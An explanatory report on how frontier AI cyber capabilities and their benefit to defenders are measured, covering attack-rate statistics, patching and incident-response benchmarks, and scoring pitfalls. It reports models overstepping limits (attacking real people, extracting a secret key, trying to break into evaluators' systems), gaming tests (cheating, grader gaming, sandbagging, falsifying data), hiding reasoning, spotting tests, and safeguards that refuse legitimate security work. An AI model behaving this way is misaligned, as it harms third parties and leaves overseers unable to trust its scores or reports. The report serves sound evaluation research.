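Astra often discussed whether its surroundings in AISI's test were real, and it correctly spotted some of the simulator's mistakes. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks. But in a preliminary version of the test, described in OpenAI's system card, the behaviour occurred in only 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the published rate was 29.2%. If Astra had attacked mainly because it recognised the simulation, the rate should have fallen. This is only weak evidence, since AISI may have changed other things between the two versions.

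A model's belief that its environment is simulated is little reassurance, because the belief can be wrong. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then overstepped. AISI could not establish how far its own agents had understood that they were dealing with real people.

Evaluators look for such suspicions in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. A chain of thought that doesn't mention an evaluation also doesn't show that the model had no suspicion,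 because OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and reveals less information that could incriminate it.

Building a test from real work can make it harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Sol and Astra each continue them in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). In one case, an employee had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. When a judging model compared Astra's simulated sessions with the originals, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with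 2.8% for Sol.

### Why switched-off safeguards still leave a risk

OpenAI and AISI ran both main tests without the usual cyber safeguards. AISI says the classifiers that detect and block harmful cyber activity would probably have stopped much of what Astra did. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone while working for an ordinary customer.

The 29.2% attack rate is more relevant to people who run models without these safeguards, including evaluators and developers. AISI's agents were running without them when they reached real people. To measure the risk in ordinary use, evaluators would also need to run the same scenarios with the safeguards on and count how many attacks get through. A safeguard that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce the rate to about 0.3%, while one that stopped half would leave it at almost 15%.

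### How many clean runs are enough?

A test can show no attacks even if the model sometimes attacks. If a model attacks in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, that chance falls just below 5% at 299 runs, so about 300 runs without an attack put the rate below 1% at 95% confidence. After many runs with no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

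| Runs without an attack | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

The first row matches the five models that took no unsanctioned action in AISI's incident. Even if all 44 of their runs had come from a single model, they couldn't have ruled out that it takes such actions in one run out of 20.

Apollo's work shows why detecting rare misbehavior takes many runs. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsification.

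A limit of 1% is also less reassuring for a model that people use heavily, because it would allow about 1,400 incidents over as many runs as Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic found a breach in six runs, or one in every 23,500, and a test would need about 70,000 clean runs to show that a new model's rate was lower than that. This comparison is rough, because many of the runs that Anthropic reviewed probably had no route to the internet, so the rate among those that did must have been higher.

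The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situation of interest. AISI's 500 runs came from 100 scenarios. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether a model attacks, five runs of the same scenario provide little more information than one. Finding no attacks in the 500 runs would then put the rate below about 3%, not 0.6%. The same caution applies to repeated runs of OpenAI's honeypot test, which used only two planted services.

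Evaluators can learn more from each run by choosing situations that provoke the behaviour, as OpenAI and AISI both did. But the resulting rate applies only to such situations, and nobody has published an estimate of how common they are. If Astra attacked in 29.2% of situations like those in AISI's test, and one task in 10,000 put it in such a situation, it would make about three attacks per 100,000 tasks. If one task in 100 did, it would make almost 300.

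## How should the benefit to defenders be measured?

A model that can find a vulnerability can help an attacker exploit it or help the software's maker fix it. When GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days during OpenAI's exploitation test, for example, OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Evaluators who measured only attacks would count this skill purely as a danger. Whether the skill causes harm depends partly on who uses it first, so evaluators also need to know how much and how quickly the model helps defenders.

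### The race between exploit and patch

Suppose a vulnerability becomes public. Attackers need 20 days to build a working exploit, and a company needs 30 days to install a patch, so the company is exposed for 10 days. AI then cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 10. The attackers are now 20 times as fast and the company three times as fast, but the exposure has only fallen from 10 days to 9.

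Other combinations give very different results:

| Who uses AI | Exploit ready after | Patch installed after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 days | 30 days | 10 |
| Only the attackers | 1 day | 30 days | 29 |
| Only the company | 20 days | 10 days | 0 |
| Both | 1 day | 10 days | 9 |
| Both, and the company installs patches faster | 1 day | 3 days | 2 |

Once an exploit takes only a day to develop, attackers can gain at most one more day by working faster. Each day the company cuts from its patching time removes a full day of exposure, so the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how fast the company patches.

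But writing the patch may be a small part of the delay. If it takes one of the company's ten days, and testing and installation take the other nine, a model that wrote patches instantly would reduce the exposure only from nine days to eight. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Project Zero that vendors took 52 days on average to fix vulnerabilities in 2021. Customers then had to install the fixes.

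Exposure is also only a rough guide to damage. If AI lets attackers hit 100 companies a day instead of one, nine days of exposure could lead to far more harm than ten days did before.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated patching in a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities for the competition, so that models could not recall the fixes from their training data. Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for an input that proved a vulnerability existed, with fewer points for later submissions.

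DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, compared with Project Zero's 52 days, which suggests that most fixes are slow for reasons other than writing the code.

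DARPA also reported a cost of about $152 per task. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful "task" could be a patch, a proof that a vulnerability existed, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted vulnerability that at least one of them patched. This overstates the cost of a fix, because seven teams worked on the same projects and also looked for real vulnerabilities. DARPA counted 18 real vulnerabilities, while a later analysis by Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

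The scores also reflect how reliably each system ran. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, mainly because its system kept running after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Reliability matters to defenders, who need a tool that works every day, but its effect on the scores makes them a poor measure of what the underlying models could do.

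### When a patch only hides the problem

The accuracy of teams' patches ranged from 23% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted vulnerabilities to Claude Code, running an early 2025 model. Its patches for 53 of them passed the automatic checks, but human reviewers found that 20 of these were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

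In one example from an older benchmark, the flaw was in the part of a programming language that translates programs before they run, but the crash occurred later, while a translated program was running. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported crash. But similar commands could still trigger the flaw, and some programs could silently produce wrong results. A company that installed this patch would wrongly think it was safe.

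Shen and colleagues measured how often simple checks miss such mistakes, using 213 patching tasks from 32 real projects. The usual check is to rerun the one input known to crash the program and see if it still crashes. Their benchmark also tries other crash-causing inputs and checks that the program still behaves correctly on harmless ones.

The best three agents passed the simple check on over 97% of tasks. When the check used more crash-causing inputs, their scores fell to between 75% and 82%, and when the program also had to keep working correctly, they solved only about half. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved, and larger budgets stopped helping well before the spending limit.

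PatchBench uses only vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the code involved in the crash, so agents would probably do better on a typical sample. But simpler benchmarks can also overstate ability if models have memorised the fixes. On the older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. To make copying harder, PatchBench moves old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the software and changes the surrounding code.

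*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a November 2026 review, is more optimistic. It concludes that agents have found, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human help. This is compatible with the PatchBench result, because the review covers what agents have achieved on particular targets, while PatchBench measures how often they succeed on a set of difficult ones. A defender who wants to install patches without human review needs to know the success rate.

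### Sorting alerts and catching phishing

Patching can't stop an attacker who has a stolen password, so defenders also have to recognise attacks in progress. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests two skills that security analysts use. The malware test has 609 questions about records of what malicious programs did when the researchers ran them in a safe environment. The threat intelligence test has 588 questions about published reports on attackers and their methods.

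Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat intelligence questions correctly. These scores look low partly because a question can have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Random guessing would score under 1% on the malware questions and under 2% on the threat intelligence questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

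Even a perfect score would not show that a model can sort alerts. An analyst must choose which of several hundred alerts to look at first, and the right choice depends on the organisation. For example, a strange login matters more on a payroll server than on a spare laptop. Deason and colleagues leave triage and incident response to a future benchmark, partly because experts may disagree about the right priorities. They cite a 2024 laboratory study in which a model helped junior analysts sort alerts faster, though it worked better as an assistant than alone.

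Phishing detection is easier to score, since evaluators know which emails are fake. Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails that over half of recipients clicked on, and also tested whether models could detect such emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 emails, with no false alarms.

That is a good result, but the set was too small to show how the model would perform across a large organisation. Even if nearly all 381 emails had been legitimate, zero false alarms would only have shown that the true rate was probably below about 0.8%. At that rate, an organisation that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day could get up to 800 false alarms, more than its analysts could sensibly check. If attackers send 1,000 phishing emails, a model that detects 97.25% of them would also miss about 27, and attackers can rewrite the ones it catches.

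### Investigating a break-in and cleaning up

After defenders detect a break-in, they have to reconstruct what the intruder did. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on this task, using security records from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, stored in 57 database tables. The agent gets an alert and a question, such as which account the attacker used next, and has to search the database for the answer.

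Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average score of 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.293. The scores include partial credit for wrong answers when the agent identifies earlier steps of the attack, so they don't show the share of questions answered correctly. An agent that finds the last step before the answer gets 0.4, and one that also finds the step before that gets 0.56. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but an analyst who identifies the wrong account may lock out an innocent employee and leave the attacker's access intact.

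ExCyTIn-Bench starts with an alert, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice an attack that triggered none. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a copy of a compromised computer's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from its security software. The agent has to look for traces that the software missed, as well as work out what happened and write a cleanup plan.

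The researchers tested 23 models on ten compromised computers. Three AI judges marked the models' reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found every problem and planned every repair on any of the computers. All the models were better at detecting problems than at planning repairs, by 34.7 percentage points in the case of GPT-5.5. Agents tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest unfinished.

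An average of 72.4% may make a model look more useful than it is. If an intruder has left three ways back in and the agent removes two, the agent scores 67%, but the intruder can still return. Evaluators should also report how often the agent removes every way back in, just as they report how often an attacking agent completes the whole attack chain.

SecRespond's agents only write a plan, and the disk doesn't change while they work. Real defenders have to contain an intruder who may react to each move. They also have to keep the business running at the same time, which the AI defenders failed to do when they stopped an attacker by making every server unreachable.

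There is less evidence on recovery. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports that an agent's response plans led to recovery times 23% shorter than those of frontier models, but only in a simulation, and the researchers want to make its assumptions about how long actions take more realistic. A real recovery may depend on whether the backups work, whether a supplier can replace a damaged machine and whether managers agree to shut down a factory over the weekend. A more convincing test would have an agent and a human team restore the same damaged network, and measure how long it takes before employees can work again and whether the intruder is still there.

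### What the UK government found in its own code

Benchmarks also leave out most of the work between finding a problem and fixing it. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a trial that included this work. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities.

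They identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious weaknesses could have let attackers bypass logins, obtain data or run their own code. In one case, an outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a public page to run code on a machine that supported a key digital service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

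But the models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. Some were real weaknesses that other protections already made harmless, and a model that saw only part of the system could miss those protections. The teams with the strongest results divided the work into small steps and used later steps to challenge earlier findings. In one team, a person still checked every line before reporting a problem. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that a good set-up mattered more than the choice of model.

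AISI had a similar experience when it searched its own research platform for vulnerabilities. Asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". But AISI found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model claimed, or impossible to exploit. Its most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time.

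Token costs can therefore be a small part of the real cost. If checking each of the government's 407 findings had taken an engineer two hours at £50 an hour, the checks would have cost £40,700, over three times as much as the tokens. The published account doesn't give the hours people spent or how many findings were wrong, so the £32 can't be compared with the cost of hiring human testers.

As with Irregular's FrontierCyber, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the models missed in the field trial. The trial also had no control group, so some of the 407 might have turned up in an ordinary scan. Evaluators could add a control group by randomly dividing the code between teams with a model and teams with only conventional tools. They could then compare how many confirmed vulnerabilities each group had fixed after 30 days, and how many hours of staff time each fix took.

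### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

People who think AI favours defenders point out that a company can search its own source code before releasing a program, while attackers often see only the finished product. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends using models this way. Defenders can also search far more code than they could before. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*, reports that models have found vulnerabilities for the UK government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find.

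Access to source code gives defenders less of an advantage when the software is open source, because attackers can read it too. Defenders may also find this advantage hard to use. The UK trial began with public code partly because teams could share it with AI providers with little extra review. A bank might hesitate to send its private code to another company, and a hospital that buys its software usually doesn't have the code.

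Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to help technology companies and security agencies prepare for models like Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long such a head start lasts. That is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, if the maker acts quickly. But some attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model, because they may get past a closed model's safeguards or steal access to it.

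The argument that AI favours attackers rests largely on slow patching. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that attackers can use newly found vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale than before. The UK's NCSC sees an increased "risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker", according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. The UK government is responding with Cyber Shield, a national programme that will use AI to find weaknesses in old systems and coordinate repairs.

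The aftermath of the AI Cyber Challenge supports both sides. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. But operators of critical infrastructure were slow to adopt the finalists' tools, some because they thought their own staff were sufficient and others because they couldn't get permission. Many also have customised equipment on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators.

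Average patching times can hide these differences. Suppose 900 companies install a patch after 3 days and 100 take 73 days. The average is 10 days, as in the earlier example, and the average exposure is again 9 days if the exploit is ready after one day. But the 100 slow companies account for 80% of the total exposure. AI could help the other 900 a great deal without protecting the companies that attackers are most likely to find unpatched.

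Attackers also need only one vulnerability that defenders have missed. Suppose a program has 100 equally hard-to-find vulnerabilities, and its maker finds and fixes 95. An attacker who then studies an old copy of the program and finds ten at random has a 42% chance that at least one still works. But if both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, so a defender who searches first gains more than in this example. Evaluators could measure the overlap by running two models separately on the same software and comparing what they find.

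The attacker's advantage is also smaller when a break-in takes several steps, because defenders can still stop it after the first. Measuring how much AI helps them do this requires tests of detection and response, which are less developed, so results on patching alone can't show which side gains more.

### Safeguards and trusted access

The model a defender can use may be much less capable than the one an evaluator tested, because safeguards can block defenders as well as criminals. A request to find an exploitable flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the program's developer. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate security work, and it expected them to cause more difficulty at launch than it ultimately intends.

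OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no matching figure for how often the safeguards interrupt defenders. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether Astra is better at telling attackers from defenders or simply refuses more often.

Suppose a model can correctly patch 80 of 100 vulnerabilities without safeguards, but its safeguards interrupt 30 of those 80 attempts, leaving an ordinary customer with 50 patches. The safeguards may still be worthwhile if they also reduce successful attacks from 80 to 5, but an evaluator would have to run both sets of tasks with the safeguards on to find out.

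Trusted-access schemes try to improve this trade-off by giving vetted users a less restricted model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. To judge such a scheme, evaluators would need to know who gets access as well as what the model can do. A large software company can probably prove a legitimate purpose, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not have the time or paperwork to apply. Wider access would help that volunteer, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal.

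How much defenders lose without special access may depend on the task. In the UK government trial, many models performed about equally well at scanning code when the teams used them well. For patching, however, the November 2026 review rates models available only to selected partners at *SoK*'s "expert" level of correctness and public models one level lower. If both findings hold more widely, public models could let both defenders and attackers find many of the vulnerabilities that defenders with special access can find, but defenders using public models would have more trouble fixing them.

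## Why can an evaluation give the wrong score?

An evaluation score depends on the model, the scaffold, the token budget, the wording of the tasks and the program that grades the answers. A fault in any of the last four can make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. Even a well-built test can be inconclusive if evaluators run it too few times.

### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools and budget. Models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed once they have them, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls the difference the elicitation gap. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases the amount of effort on the resources of the relevant attackers. A novice may only type a prompt, while an intelligence agency could spend months building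 a scaffold and fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose).

The easiest mistake is to set the token budget too small, which makes the score too low. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completions. On AISI's narrow tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

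A model's score also depends on whether it can submit more than one answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models answer repeatedly on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, which raised average scores by 6 to 17 percentage points. Attackers can often try again too. For example, they can see at once whether a stolen password works on a login page.

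Sometimes the grading software is at fault. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks made up of cybersecurity questions. The software for one benchmark cut off each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software graded an empty reply. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. When Berriche and colleagues tested ten models under uniform settings, nine moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

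Tasks can be broken as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected set of programming tasks, repairs or removes 480 of the original 731. Some of the originals tested requirements that the instructions never mentioned, which made scores too low. In 22 others, the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, which made scores too high. Cybersecurity benchmarks have similar problems. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated checker on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the answer key, and it flagged the key as wrong in 238. The error rate across all the questions is probably much lower, because they checked only suspicious ones.

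### Unable or unwilling?

A model that refuses a task scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) used three prompts to test 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a public collection. Under one prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of the 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. It passed four or five tasks under each of the other prompts, so a score of about zero would have been a poor measure of its ability. The researchers excluded that run.

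They could do this only because they had read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it found refusals and faulty use of tools, neither of which shows up in a pass rate. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of review, in which reviewers label each recorded failure as a genuine failure, a marking error, a broken task or unclear, and count only genuine failures against the agent. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, recommends reporting explicit refusals separately from empty replies. It also warns that a developer can change a score by adding a filter, without changing what the model can do.

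Safeguards can make a model score below its ability, so evaluators ask developers to switch them off. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks with safeguards on and 60% with them off. The 60% is the better estimate of its ability, and the 50-point difference is the effect of the safeguards in that test.

A model may still refuse a task after evaluators switch off its filters, because it learned to refuse in training. Evaluators can rephrase the request, try again or fine-tune the model to comply. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, is a harder problem. The transcript may look like that of a model that tried and failed. Fine-tuning can help detect sandbagging, because a large rise in the model's score after a little training on similar tasks suggests that it already had most of the skill. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If a model still fails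 with safeguards off, a good scaffold, a large budget and some fine-tuning, it most likely lacks the ability, though it might still succeed with a better scaffold.

### Answers from memory and from the web

Contamination makes scores too high, because the model can recall a solution from its training data instead of working one out. OpenAI was worried about this, so it retested GPT-6 Astra on newer vulnerabilities after the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Astra scored lower, but that could also mean the newer set was harder. Evaluators could check by testing a model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also scored lower on the newer set, memory couldn't be the reason. But a model that old might be too weak to solve anything in either set.

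An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of AISI's American counterpart CAISI, searched its records in 2025 and found that agents had solved tasks this way in 0.3% of Cybench runs. They found more cheating on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit published vulnerabilities. In 4.8% of runs, the agent passed by overloading the server until it crashed, without using the vulnerability. They call this "grader gaming" because the agent takes advantage of a gap in the automatic scoring.

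Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode found far more cheating on Cybench. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 210 tasks and cheated on 78 of them (37.1%). On average, they passed 41.5% of tasks but only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, eight of them with some cheating.

The 37.1% is a share of passes, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. As a share of all runs, the cheating rate in the newer study was about 15%, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Its models were newer, and Kouremetis and colleagues used a broad definition of cheating that counted any web search naming the competition a task came from, even if the agent never found the solution. They also gave the agents search tools and, in this part of the study, did not forbid their use. A person told to find a flag might reasonably have searched too. The score is still misleading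 if evaluators want to know whether the model can solve an unpublished problem.

A short instruction not to search for solutions or read the flag from the test's own files reduced the share of cheated passes to 14.7%. A sterner instruction, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced it to 5.9%. Web searches fell sharply under the sterner prompt, but agents searched their own test environment for the answer in slightly more tasks (20, up from 15). Blocking access to the answer is safer than relying on the prompt.

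### AISI's analysis of cheating

In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of five models on its own cyber tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules in order to reach the goal by an unintended route. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

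| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All five percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. If each model was run that many times, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

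The rates are lower bounds because AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts, and that monitor may have missed some cases. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples people had already found. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace monitoring them. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence of cheating. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any. In 40% of Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

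These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. Outsiders have less information about cheating in developers' own tests. Kouremetis and colleagues found that, in their published reports, none of the four developers in the study that evaluate cyber capabilities reported checking those results for cheating.

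### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Suppose a model attempts a task in 20 runs, solving it honestly in eight, cheating successfully in six and failing in six. If evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, it scores 8 of 20, or 40%. If they count them as successes, it scores 14 of 20, or 70%. If they leave them out, it scores 8 of 14, or 57%.

The choice made a large difference when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

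| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |
| No run at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the other runs, which is unlikely if models cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

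The Cybench study shows how wrong the first assumption can be. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, but only eight of them legitimately. With the milder instruction, it passed 20, all legitimately. Counting its cheating runs as failures would have given it a score of 35%, although it could solve 87% of the tasks without cheating. Each figure comes from one run per task, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a result by about four tasks, but the difference here is twelve. When cheating is common, evaluators should close the loophole and run the task again.

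In a cyber evaluation, some cheating is also evidence of skill. Copying a published solution shows little skill, but breaking into the scoring system is itself an attack, though not the one the task was meant to test. AISI saw an agent attempt this on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A score of zero would be correct for that task, but it would leave out the attempted break-in, which was the most important thing that happened.

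### Three successes in ten runs

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. On The Last Ones, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 runs for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, but the second model may not be twice as likely to succeed.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small numbers of runs. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the ends of the interval are

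(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 of 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it comes to (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference is due to chance. An interval for the difference itself is a better guide, and it runs from Mythos Preview being about 12 percentage points worse to about 60 points better. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Mythos Preview is probably the stronger model on this range, especially since it also completed Cooling Tower, but these 20 runs aren't enough to establish that.

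Evaluators would need about 42 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. This is affordable, since 42 runs of 100 million tokens would cost just under $10,000 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

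Even a perfect score should be reported with a confidence interval. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

As with Zero Energy, repeated runs on one network provide little evidence about other networks. Suppose a model can always break into 40% of company networks and never into the rest. If evaluators run it ten times on one network, it will succeed either every time or never. Ten successes would give a confidence interval of 72% to 100%, which is correct for that network but far above the 40% success rate across all companies. Running the model once on each of ten different networks would use the same number of tokens and give a much better estimate of the overall rate, but it would require building nine more networks.

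### Secret tasks and independent evaluators

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Berriche and colleagues found the line-break fault because they could run the benchmark's software themselves. A private test may contain similar faults, and readers of its results have to trust that the evaluators have found them.

Publishing everything can help attackers. They could use a working exploit for an unpatched vulnerability, so OpenAI couldn't safely publish the exploits Astra built from two zero-days until the software's maintainers had fixed the vulnerabilities. Attackers could also use transcripts of successful attacks as instructions. *FUSE* publishes overall statistics and edited transcripts, and gives only vetted researchers access to the raw material. Evaluators could also publish private tasks after replacing them,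 or let a second organisation rerun a random sample. Either step would make serious mistakes easier to catch, though it wouldn't let everyone check the results.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the terms of access can limit what they publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

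Evaluators paid by developers have a further conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can hire a different one next time. This could bias the score in either direction, since a developer may want a low score to justify releasing a model or a high one to advertise it to security companies. Developers also fund research on how evaluators should work. For example, Google supported *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study of outside experts' access to models. Google's support doesn't show that the study is biased, and developers are among the few organisations with both the money and an immediate reason to pay for such work. A contract that guarantees payment and the right to publish, whatever the result, would reduce the evaluator's conflict of interest.

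### The price of a realistic test

Internet access makes a test more realistic because attackers have it. Without it, a model may fail because it can't download a tool that any attacker could easily get. But agents can also use the internet to look up solutions, and they can target people outside the test, as some of AISI's agents did in July 2026.

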